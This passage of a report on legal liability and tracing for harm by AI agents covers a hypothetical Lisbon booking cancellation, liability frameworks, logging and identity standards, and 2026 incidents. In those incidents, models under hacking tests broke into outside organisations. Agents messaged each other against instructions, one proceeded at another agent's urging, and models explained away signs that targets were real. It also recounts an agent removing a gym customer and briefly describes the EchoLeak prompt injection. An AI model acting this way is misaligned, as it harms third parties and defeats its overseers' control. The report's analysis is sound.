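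*Mobley* complicates the view that whoever puts an agent to work should pay, because it applies agency law to a supplier. If courts applied the same reasoning to travel, a software company whose product decides which bookings to cancel might count as the travel firm's agent. But *Mobley* depends on the wording of discrimination laws, and no equivalent law protects people from losing an apartment booking.

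### The defence that California removed

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with the kind of argument that Air Canada made. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute leaves other defences in place. Applied to the Lisbon case, the travel firm could still:

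- **dispute causation**, for example by showing that the reservations firm's system returned the wrong booking;
- **dispute foreseeability**, by arguing that it could not have expected this kind of harm;
- **point to others' fault**, so that the software company or the reservations firm bears a share;
- **use any other defence** that the law allows.

AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation either. The stranger would still have to prove negligence or another recognised claim, including that the travel firm owed a duty to prevent a purely financial loss.

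The ban may be narrower than it looks, because the same facts can support both a forbidden defence and a permitted one. The travel firm cannot argue that the agent did it by itself, but it can present evidence that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The law most clearly affects a defendant with no other defence. It also covers developers and users alike, so it doesn't settle which of them is responsible. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) makes this point and proposes a way to divide the responsibility.

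### Tools, joint plans and drift

Yao's framework borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans fit and each responds to the other. Yao does not claim that software can share a plan in this sense, only that users often rely on agents as if it could. The law already has rules for human plans that go wrong, and Yao matches them to three kinds of interaction:

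- **Pure tool use:** the person controls every step. The ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- **Collaborative planning:** the person and the agent each contribute to the plan. If the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, the agent resembles an independent contractor, so the user is not automatically liable. If the agent gives advice and a person carries it out, the agent resembles a specialist consultant, and the result depends on whether it disclosed its uncertainty.
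- **Autonomous drift:** the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to a "frolic", in which an employee abandons the job for private business and the employer stops being liable. The developer would then face strict product liability.

To classify a harmful step, a court would use the agent's log to answer four questions. Did a person set a goal? Does a chain of sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by doing something irreversible or affecting a third party?

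In the Lisbon case, the answer to all four questions is yes. The customer wanted to move a stay, cancelling a June booking was a step towards that, the settings allowed it, and nobody confirmed a final cancellation that affected a stranger. The case is therefore collaborative planning. The other rows in the table describe cases with different facts.

| Category | What happens | Who would probably pay |
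|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The customer selects the right booking and presses "cancel", but the software cancels the one below it | Software company, for a defective product |
| Collaborative planning, with the agent choosing the means | The agent cancels the other Keller's stay while moving the customer's | Software company or travel firm, for allowing final cancellations without approval |
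| Collaborative planning, with a person following advice | The agent tells a travel clerk which booking to cancel, and the clerk does so | Travel firm if the agent warned that two guests shared the name; software company if it presented the match as certain |
| Autonomous drift | After moving the stay, the agent starts cancelling other guests' bookings to tidy up duplicate names | Software company, for a defective design |

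The customer does not pay in any of these cases, although Yao would assign some fault to a user who knowingly switched off approvals. The travel firm faces a greater risk of liability because it deployed the agent and could have restricted its permissions. Yao's framework therefore supports liability for deployers much more than for users.

Yao discusses a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said that he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that a general request for access does not authorise a commitment of that size. The organisers might answer that Heyneman had let the agent negotiate in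 his name and that they had relied on it, which is an argument from apparent authority. Yao's rules mainly cover compensation for harm and do not fully settle when an agent's agreement binds its user.

The framework also departs from the law it borrows. When a human contractor causes harm, the client may escape liability, but the victim can still sue the contractor. Software has no money, so Yao holds liable whoever left the agent without proper limits. This is sensible, but the contractor rule does not require it. Strict product liability would not help much with purely financial losses such as Keller's. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that it concerns mainly American law. It also needs good logs, which a likely defendant usually holds, so Yao would let courts treat missing logs as evidence of a defective design.

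### The fitness class in Australia

In the Australian fitness-class case, a real incident, the user had also set up the agent. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that a man identified only as Andrew had been using the OpenClaw harness with one of Anthropic's Claude models to book gym classes. He asked the agent to move him up a waiting list. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another customer, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. He asked it to undo the change, but it could not.

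There is little public evidence about the incident. The story comes from Andrew, whose employer sells AI products, and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that this made many readers sceptical. The government's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), published advice about the incident but based its description on the ABC's report.

If the account is accurate, Andrew chose the task, gave the agent its access and gained a place in the queue, so the case for making him pay is about as strong as it gets for a private user. But he did not ask the agent to remove anyone. A human agent would probably have had no implied authority to exploit a weakness in someone else's system, and Andrew's attempt to reverse the change counts against ratification. Under Yao's test, removing a rival was an unauthorised means to the goal he had set, so this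 would be collaborative planning and not drift. Andrew would not be automatically liable. Scrutiny would shift to whoever designed or configured an agent that could do this without asking, which would include Andrew to some extent because he ran the harness himself.

Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that only a legal person can be liable and that software is not one. Those who could be liable include Andrew, OpenClaw's developers, Anthropic and the gym, whose system let one customer cancel another's place. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access and review what they do. As such advice becomes better known, courts may more readily find users careless for ignoring it.

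### When everyone was careful

Three months before that report, Singapore's IMDA published a similar but hypothetical case. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records discussions among more than 20 lawyers from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. It describes seven kinds of actor: model developers, tooling providers, platform providers, system providers, deployers, end users and affected third parties. An annex adds the companies that supply and operate the orchestration layer. For each actor, the annex lists what it does and does not control, the mistakes it could make and the laws that might apply.

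In IMDA's case, a user named Alice asks a general-purpose assistant to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. She has told it to check with her before any high-impact action. The cloud service that holds her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. The intrusion disrupts the service further and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people have their identities stolen. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the action high-impact but decided not to wait for Alice, who was asleep.

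The group first considered negligence, asking what each company controlled and what reasonable care would have required. The model developer could train the model to follow instructions and disclose how often it fails to ask for confirmation. The system provider could test the agent for unsafe actions and build in human oversight. It was less clear whether these companies owed any duty to strangers, because such a duty might be owed to everyone in the world. Some members thought that a company with more control over an agent had a closer relationship to the agent's potential victims.

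Unpredictable behaviour does not automatically defeat a negligence claim, because only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company using it might not expect theft but should expect that the agent could lose people money. By the same reasoning, the travel firm could foresee that an agent with power over bookings might deprive someone of a stay. Some members went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one accepts that risk. If this argument were applied fully, every kind of harm would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability.

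Attributing knowledge to a company is harder. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a technical failure led automated trading software to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court upheld the trades. To decide whether the company that profited knew of the mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew when writing the software. This test works for a program with fixed rules, but an AI agent may do something its programmer never considered.

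IMDA accepts that the accident in Alice's case could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. It does not decide who should then pay, but suggests considering how clearly each company disclosed the agent's limits, what its contracts disclaimed, who benefited, who had insurance and whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent. The group also discussed making several companies strictly liable together, with one paying the victim first and recovering shares from the others. Possible limits included a cap on compensation, a restriction to high-risk uses or consumer products, and a cut-off for victims too many steps removed from the agent's action.

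Members disagreed about strict liability. Some thought it would spare victims a complicated dispute. Others worried that it would treat careful and careless companies alike and give users less reason to act responsibly. A majority thought existing law could handle many cases, although proving them would be difficult and expensive. That view is reasonable for ordinary accidents, but when a company was careful and harm happened anyway, the victim bears the loss unless the rule changes.

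### Making the operator pay without fault

The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that anyone who runs a model be liable for its actions as if they had carried them out themselves. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The main purpose is to make companies invest in preventing harm rather than in paperwork that protects them from blame. One commenter adds that a no-fault rule, unlike negligence, would not discourage companies from looking for risks.

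The essay holds responsible whoever runs the model, which is different from giving it a task. In its examples, Anthropic answers for Claude even on Google's hardware, Google answers for another company's model if it runs that model itself, and a private person answers for a model that they download and run. In the Lisbon case, the customer and the travel firm would owe nothing if the model company ran the model on its own servers. If the software company had downloaded an open model, it would pay instead. Who pays for the same mistake by the same agent could therefore depend on where the model ran. This rule is easy to apply, but it would often leave out the company that decided what the agent was allowed to do. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host or deploy a model may deserve a share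 when their choices contribute to the harm.

The essay proposes extending the rule to criminal law, which drew the strongest objections. One commenter compared it to a dog bite, where the owner may have to pay the medical bills but nobody would prosecute the owner as if they had bitten the victim. Others pointed out that small operators could set up companies with few assets to absorb the liability. The author replies that courts would usually fine companies rather than imprison anyone, and that the law could be more lenient with individuals. But if fines are the aim, civil liability could provide much of the same incentive without asking a court to find criminal intent in software, which makes the civil version of the proposal considerably stronger.

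### What users cannot see

Any rule that makes users pay has to answer the objection that they cannot inspect or foresee what they are blamed for. The customer in the Lisbon case saw only a chat window and could not have known that the sub-agent had returned a stranger's booking. Alice gave her agent a sensible instruction, which it did not follow. IMDA's group suggested judging someone like her by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that such a person should have to watch an agent constantly. A user who had to do that would save little time by using the agent.

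The objection is much weaker for a business. The travel firm could not inspect the model either, but it could run trial cancellations, ask the software company about known errors and require staff approval. It also chose to use the agent on thousands of bookings, while the customer used it to move one. It seems reasonable to expect ordinary care from consumers, such as reading a request for approval before agreeing to it, and to hold businesses responsible for more.

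A business may still face losses that it could not have prevented, but strict liability need not imply that it was to blame for them. The travel firm could pay the stranger because it profits from the service, and then claim from the software company if the fault was in the product. That claim depends on the contract between them, though, and a small travel agency may have signed away most of its rights.

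### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance turns an unpredictable loss into a regular cost. On the earlier figures, a customer who makes one cancellation a year has an expected cost of 30 cents, and administering a separate policy for that customer would cost far more. The travel firm could buy a single policy for all its bookings and add a small charge to each one, which is another reason to make the deployer liable rather than each user.

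Insurers have begun to sell this kind of cover. Yao cites HSB, part of Munich Re, which announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. Insurers could offer lower premiums for agents that ask for approval before high-risk actions and keep reliable logs. This would reward care even where the deployer is liable regardless of fault. But Yao warns that insurance alone can make companies careless, since the insurer pays for their mistakes.

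AI agents are also harder to insure than cars, because many share a model and can fail together. If 100 travel firms used similar booking agents, their expected losses would be €6 million a year. If an update to the shared model made wrong cancellations ten times as common, losses would rise to an annual rate of €60 million, and every firm would claim at once. An insurer would need larger reserves or a limit on what it pays, and either would make the cover less useful.

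A compensation fund could help where insurance does not. Many countries have such funds for people injured by uninsured drivers. A similar fund for harm caused by agents could pay when the liable company is bankrupt, when nobody was careless or when the victim cannot identify the right defendant. On the same figures, a charge of 30 cents per cancellation would cover the expected losses, but not the expense of running the fund. The other Keller could recover €4,000 without proving negligence or waiting for several companies to argue about their shares.

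A flat charge gives companies no reason to improve, so the fund would need to charge more to those with bad records or recover money from those at fault. It would also have to confirm that an agent had caused the loss, which in the Lisbon case would require records from at least the software company and the reservations firm.

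## Tracing harm through sub-agents, tools and several companies

Somebody has to establish what happened, whichever company the law makes responsible. A company that has paid a victim also needs evidence to recover a share from another company. That evidence is hard to assemble when one company's orchestrator hands work to another company's agent, because each company holds only part of the record.

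### How the trail gets lost

Instructions can change as they pass from one agent to another. In the invented Lisbon case, the booking agent's model turns the customer's request into a search, and the reservations firm's sub-agent turns that search into a database query and writes a new text answer. Any of these steps can drop an important detail, such as the name of the agency that sold the stay. The software company receives the sub-agent's answer but not its reasoning, so it cannot tell where the detail was lost.

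The records may also be deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed with some approved customers to store nothing by default. If the customer made the request in April, the model company's copy could be deleted before the other Keller arrived in Lisbon in June.

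An investigator could run the agent again, but a model may respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose the agent cancels the wrong stay in one out of six cases with matching names. The chance that ten reruns would all go well is then about 16% ((5/6)^10 ≈ 0.16), and it would take 17 reruns to bring that chance below 5%. A rerun that did reproduce the mistake would show only that the agent can make it. Each rerun would also need the same model version, settings, harness code and bookings as on the day of the mistake, and the model company may have replaced the model since then.

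Even good records may not show which agent caused a failure. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which the best AI methods identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the failures, and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. Newer models may do much better, but they would still need the records.

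### Three explanations for one cancellation

The stranger knows only that the apartment is gone. At least three explanations would fit:

- **The model misread the request.** The search result named another agency, but the model still treated the stay as the customer's.
- **A tool returned a misleading result.** The sub-agent relies on another supplier's search tool, which left out the agency's name, so the stay looked like the customer's.
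- **The sub-agent exceeded its instructions.** The booking agent told it to cancel the stay only if the travel firm had sold it, and the sub-agent cancelled it anyway.

| Record | Who holds it | Model misread | Tool misled | Sub-agent exceeded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation instruction | Software company, as sent; reservations firm, as received | Sets no condition | Sets no condition | Allows cancellation only if the travel firm sold the stay |
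| Search result that reached the booking agent | Software company | Names another agency | Names no agency | Could be either |
| Search tool's original output | Reservations firm, perhaps the tool's supplier | Names another agency | Names no agency | Could be either |
| Sub-agent's log | Reservations firm | Follows the instruction | Follows the instruction | Ignores the condition |
| Model's written reasoning | Model company, and the software company if it receives a copy | Overlooks the agency's name | Has no agency's name to consider | Includes the condition |

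The cancellation instruction and the search result are enough to distinguish these explanations. The software company has both, and the travel firm may have copies in its log, but the stranger has neither. The search tool's original output is still worth obtaining. If it named the agency but the sub-agent left the name out of its summary, the mistake was the reservations firm's, not the tool supplier's.

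Assuming the law lets the stranger recover a purely financial loss, the best company to claim against depends on which explanation is correct. If the model misread the request, the stranger's best claim is against the software company, whose harness acted on the proposal. The model company may share the liability if its model was prone to this error. If the tool misled the agent, the main claim is against the reservations firm, which could try to recover the money from the tool's supplier. If the sub-agent exceeded its instructions, the main claim is again against the reservations firm, and the software company can show that it gave a safe instruction.

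Two of the faults need hardly any tracing. The software company's settings show that nobody had to approve cancellations, and the reservations firm's rules show that an agency could cancel a stay it had not sold. A lawyer for the stranger would probably start with these. The detailed logs matter more for deciding how to divide the bill and whether the model company or the tool's supplier has to contribute.

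Burgess's proposed rule would need even less tracing, because anyone free to refuse an output is responsible for accepting it. A false search result would not excuse the software company, which could have rejected the result. But the reservations firm was also free to refuse the cancellation, so the rule holds both companies responsible without determining each one's share of the responsibility.

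### What an investigator would ask for

Aviation investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to agents and look for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how companies built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person. One accident can involve all three. In Lisbon, the missing approval rule would be a system factor, a misleading search result would be a contextual factor, and a misread request would be a cognitive error.

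The paper then lists the records that would help identify each cause:

- **Activity logs** contain the prompts, the outside information, the model's reasoning and actions, and the inputs and outputs of each part of the harness.
- **System documentation and access** cover the exact versions, a history of changes and, for serious incidents, secure access to the model and the harness code.
- **Tool information** covers what each tool could do, any errors, and its state before, during and after the agent used it.

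Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted logs and that companies keep fuller ones for investigators. They also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so in the Lisbon case that reasoning is weaker evidence than the cancellation instruction or the search result.

Without such records, outsiders cannot judge whether Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was adequate. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public accounts do not establish whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway, and these failures may need different remedies. EchoLeak involved only one company's assistant, and an investigation across several companies would have to obtain such records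 from each of them.

### Laws written for one agent at a time

In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Anita Srinivasan argues that current liability law assumes one developer, one deployer and one user directing one agent. That assumption fails when an orchestrator chooses other companies' agents while it works, because no person selected the combination that caused the harm. California's ban on blaming the AI, AB 316, does not indicate which of several companies should pay. Srinivasan identifies difficulties with three established doctrines:

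- **Component parts.** Product liability assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer "assembled" a product from agents it never selected.
- **Employer's liability.** A court needs to identify a principal who authorised the act, but the chain of authority becomes unclear when agents delegate to one another.
- **Joint wrongdoers.** Several companies can share liability for one harm, but a court cannot divide it fairly without knowing what each agent contributed.

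The Lisbon case is easier than the cases Srinivasan has in mind, because the software company chose the reservations firm's sub-agent before any customer used it. The argument would apply fully if the booking agent had found the sub-agent in an online directory during the task. The argument also fits American law better than the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which has rules for components that a manufacturer authorised someone else to connect. Even under the directive, a company might dispute whether it authorised a connection that its software made by itself.

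Srinivasan wants legislators to require traceability before courts have to improvise. At every handoff between agents, a log would record which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would carry a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. Legislators would also specify how several developers share liability.

A log of the Lisbon handoff would show whether the sub-agent exceeded its instructions. It might not show why a search result was misleading, because the search tool is inside the reservations firm's system and is not necessarily an agent. A rule that covers only handoffs between agents would therefore miss some evidence.

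### What the AI Act requires companies to log

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. An authority can request the provider's logs. Keeping logs for six months would probably have preserved the Lisbon evidence, but these duties do not cover the booking agent. For high-risk uses such as recruitment, the duties begin only in December 2027.

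Even then, the duties will leave gaps when agents work together. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, it does not specifically require a record of messages between agents, or a shared task number that would let an investigator match two companies' logs. Providers must keep only the logs "under their control", so they need not obtain their suppliers' logs, although the written agreement required by Article 25(4) could give them access.

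The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 might narrow this gap. According to Nugteren, they would treat linked agents as a single system if the agents together serve a high-risk purpose, which suggests that the system provider's logging should cover all of them. But the guidelines do not cover harm that arises when separately controlled agents interact and no single arrangement has a high-risk purpose.

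Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Nugteren points out that the article gives providers no way to combine their findings. The draft guidelines on incident reporting also have no channel for users, researchers or civil society groups, who may notice a pattern that can't be seen in any single company's logs. Nugteren recommends such a channel, along with common logging standards and coordinated investigations. Nugteren also proposes piloting the technical standards and investigation methods before making them formal requirements.

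### Counting agents and finding their owners

A log is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent it describes. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a group of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The logs record a version of Claude that nobody claims, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

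Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects each action to a responsible person, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Thick identity separates AI agents from one another according to whether they have stable and coherent goals. The stranger in Lisbon needs a solvent company to sue, so thin identity would be enough, whether the booking agent and its sub-agent count as one agent or two.

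They consider thick identity necessary because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do, so the law should also give the agents a reason to behave. They propose the "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and would approve its actions with a secure digital certificate. An A-corp would need money and computing power to pursue its goals, so the threat of damages should make the agents running it more careful.

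An A-corp with enough assets could at least pay compensation. But the certificate works better for contracts than for accidents, because a supplier can refuse to sell to an agent without one, while an agent can break into a network without showing one. The claim about incentives also assumes that the agents pursue long-term goals that a fine would obstruct, which is a much stronger assumption than tracing requires.

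Other proposals focus on linking agents to people and companies. Nugteren suggests that agents carry identifiers that other systems and investigators can verify, and that independent bodies certify properties such as the tools an agent can use. Spruce Systems (2026), which sells identity software, told the US standards agency NIST that each agent needs an identifier that is unique within its operating environment and a record of what it may do.

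*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and proposes an independent register that ties AI systems and data to identified legal persons. It argues that current technical standards can confirm that an agent exists and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. For the Lisbon chain, a useful register would need a separate entry for each layer:

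| Layer | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Model | Model company |
| Harness and approval rules | Software company |
| Authority to act for customers | Travel firm |
| Sub-agent and its cancellation rules | Reservations firm |
| Search tool behind the sub-agent | Tool supplier |

The stranger's lawyer could use such a register to find out whom to ask for records. The register would not show which layer failed, and its entries would need updating whenever a company changed suppliers. Fraudsters are also unlikely to register, so the scheme would depend on businesses turning unregistered agents away.

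### What standards bodies published in 2026

In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). They asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how a company could link those actions to a person's approval. They proposed adapting existing standards such as OAuth, which lets one program use another on someone's behalf without that person's password. The first project would cover agents inside businesses and exclude "external agents from untrusted sources", so it would not address the hardest cases of tracing harm across companies.

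Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. In August, NIST drew on them in *Back to the Future* to warn against giving agents their users' passwords. If the travel firm's clerks and its booking agent shared one login, the reservations firm could not tell from its log whether a person or an agent had cancelled the stay. NIST therefore wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to whoever operates them. It considers this harder for consumers' agents, because a business has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself.

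In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that programs use to reach a service. A thief can use some of these tokens as easily as their owner can, so a token in a log does not prove who acted. A set of design principles followed in October, which Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, presented with three colleagues. But the project itself was still at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, offered a summary of the responses and invited further comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

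Other bodies are working on related problems. Srinivasan mentions OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that has published a common format for recording agents' actions and tool calls. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, discussed agent identity in several sessions at its 127th meeting, including one on delegation and traceability. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that these discussions exposed a confusion between a piece of software and one running copy of it. The reservations firm may need only the software's identity to decide whether to accept a request, but an investigator has to find the running copy that sent it.

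### Privacy, cost and security

Detailed records of an agent's work can reveal a lot about its user. In Flanagan's example, a list of the airline websites someone visited would reveal less than their instructions to an agent, which could disclose a medical condition, a budget and a job interview they want to hide from their employer. A permanent identifier could also let companies combine records of one person's activities across many services. Flanagan adds that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who its user is.

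Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop where 30 experts faced the same conflict: the records that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance. They suggest layered logs that give different people different access, and separate retention periods for routine data and evidence of an incident. In the Lisbon case, the reservations firm could see the task number and the instruction, but only a court or an investigator could match them to the customer's conversation, and nobody would need to learn why the customer was going to Lisbon.

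Storage is probably a small part of the cost. If each of the booking agent's 200,000 cancellations a year produced a megabyte of text, they would fill 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Agreeing on a common format, protecting the records and paying experts to interpret them would cost much more, especially for a small company. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an accident is more likely or would be more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases. This is a sensible compromise, and it could also cover irreversible cancellations.

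The logs also need protection, because they may hold personal data, trade secrets and sometimes passwords to other systems. NIST notes that companies often leave access tokens unprotected in them. A company that expects a lawsuit may also have a reason to alter its records. To guard against this, each company could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of every entry as it is made. The body could then detect later changes without reading the contents, but it could not tell whether the original entry was complete or true.

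### Paying without proof

Another response is to make payment depend less on tracing. Joint liability lets the victim claim the whole loss from any liable company. Srinivasan also mentions a presumption that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The Product Liability Directive already has presumptions that help some victims, though not those who have lost only money.

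A presumption against the software company would give it a good reason to keep logs. It could defend itself by producing the cancellation instruction if that instruction had excluded other agencies' bookings. But it would need the reservations firm's records to prove that the search tool had misled its agent, so its contract should give it a right to them. The presumption would be harsh on a small developer whose suppliers refuse to cooperate.

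Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes a liability arrangement for AI agents similar to the British system for self-driving cars. It would also move more of the liability from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. Under the British system, an insurer compensates the victim promptly, without waiting for fault to be traced, and then claims the money back from the manufacturer or software developer that was best placed to prevent the accident. Insurers need operating data to recover their money from the right company, so the system requires manufacturers to share it.

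If nobody traces faults, the companies may have too little reason to prevent them. In the earlier example, an ownership check costs the software company €15,000 a year and prevents €48,000 of harm. If three companies always split the losses equally, the check saves the software company €16,000 a year, slightly more than it costs. If four companies split them, it saves only €12,000, so the software company is better off without it, even though the check would prevent far more harm than it costs.

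*Law at the Speed of AI* adds that strict liability could deter companies from using agents if they could not practically manage or insure the risk. Joint liability also requires at least one defendant the victim can identify. If an agent cancels the apartment with a stolen login and nobody can find out who was running it, the stranger may be able to claim only against the reservations firm, for letting the cancellation through.

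## The 2026 break-ins by models under test

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers announced that their own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill, so it was clear who owned the agents. The companies also published unusually full accounts of what they had told the models, who had set up the tests and what went wrong. We can therefore check the arguments about documentation and responsibility against real cases.

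### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack by an AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried it out. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, inside its own research systems. It configured the environment and meant to keep the models off the internet. It left out safeguards that it applies to its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. The models looked elsewhere for answers to the exercises and took some from Hugging Face.

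OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents exchanged messages and divided up the work, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. They obtained limited private data and login credentials from Hugging Face, while agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test material into a public dataset. The models also used accounts on four other services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Some agents refused to take part. Another acknowledged in its written reasoning that its task did not include attacking Hugging Face, but carried on after a different agent told it to go ahead.

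OpenAI had some warning. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

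All four incidents occurred in exercises that an outside company, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. In each exercise, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. In fact, the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection.

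| Model | Who was harmed | How the model treated signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties whose systems it entered | Not yet studied in depth; it had been unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company whose user data it downloaded and whose records it deleted | Recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise included it |
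| Claude Mythos 5 | The owners of 15 systems that ran its harmful software, including a security company whose database it reached | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | A company whose application it entered | Stopped once it realised that the target was real |

When Anthropic reported the first three incidents, it had made contact with two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. They might never have found out if Anthropic had not looked for such incidents.

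Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### A misconfigured test and a reckless model

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to a failure of the harness and the company's operations than to misalignment, because its prompt had misinformed Claude and Claude seemed to believe it. By September, the company had changed its view, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. It still considered the misconfiguration one cause, but now also blamed the models' recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. It linked this to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that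 its surroundings are real.

To separate these causes, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

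Fixing the test environment would have prevented more harm than improving the model. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed off as intended. In a similar exercise that Anthropic built, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If those rates held in real conditions, switching to a newer model would have prevented about five in eight of the harmful runs (50 ÷ 80). Anthropic is cautious about applying these results outside a simulation.

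But an operator can seal off a test, whereas a booking agent has to reach outside systems to do its job. The model's own restraint therefore matters more in a product than in these exercises. A separate British test also suggests that this restraint matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. A misconfigured connection cannot explain that case, although Anthropic had not yet finished analysing it.

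OpenAI also describes two kinds of cause: misaligned behaviour that training may have reinforced, and safeguards that it had not extended to the test. After the incident, it measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could reduce this rate more than a hundredfold. This is the largest effect of a harness in any of the evidence so far, but the measurement comes from the company whose product uses that harness, and OpenAI does not say in its summary how much the harness and the prompt each contributed.

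### What a document could have warned of

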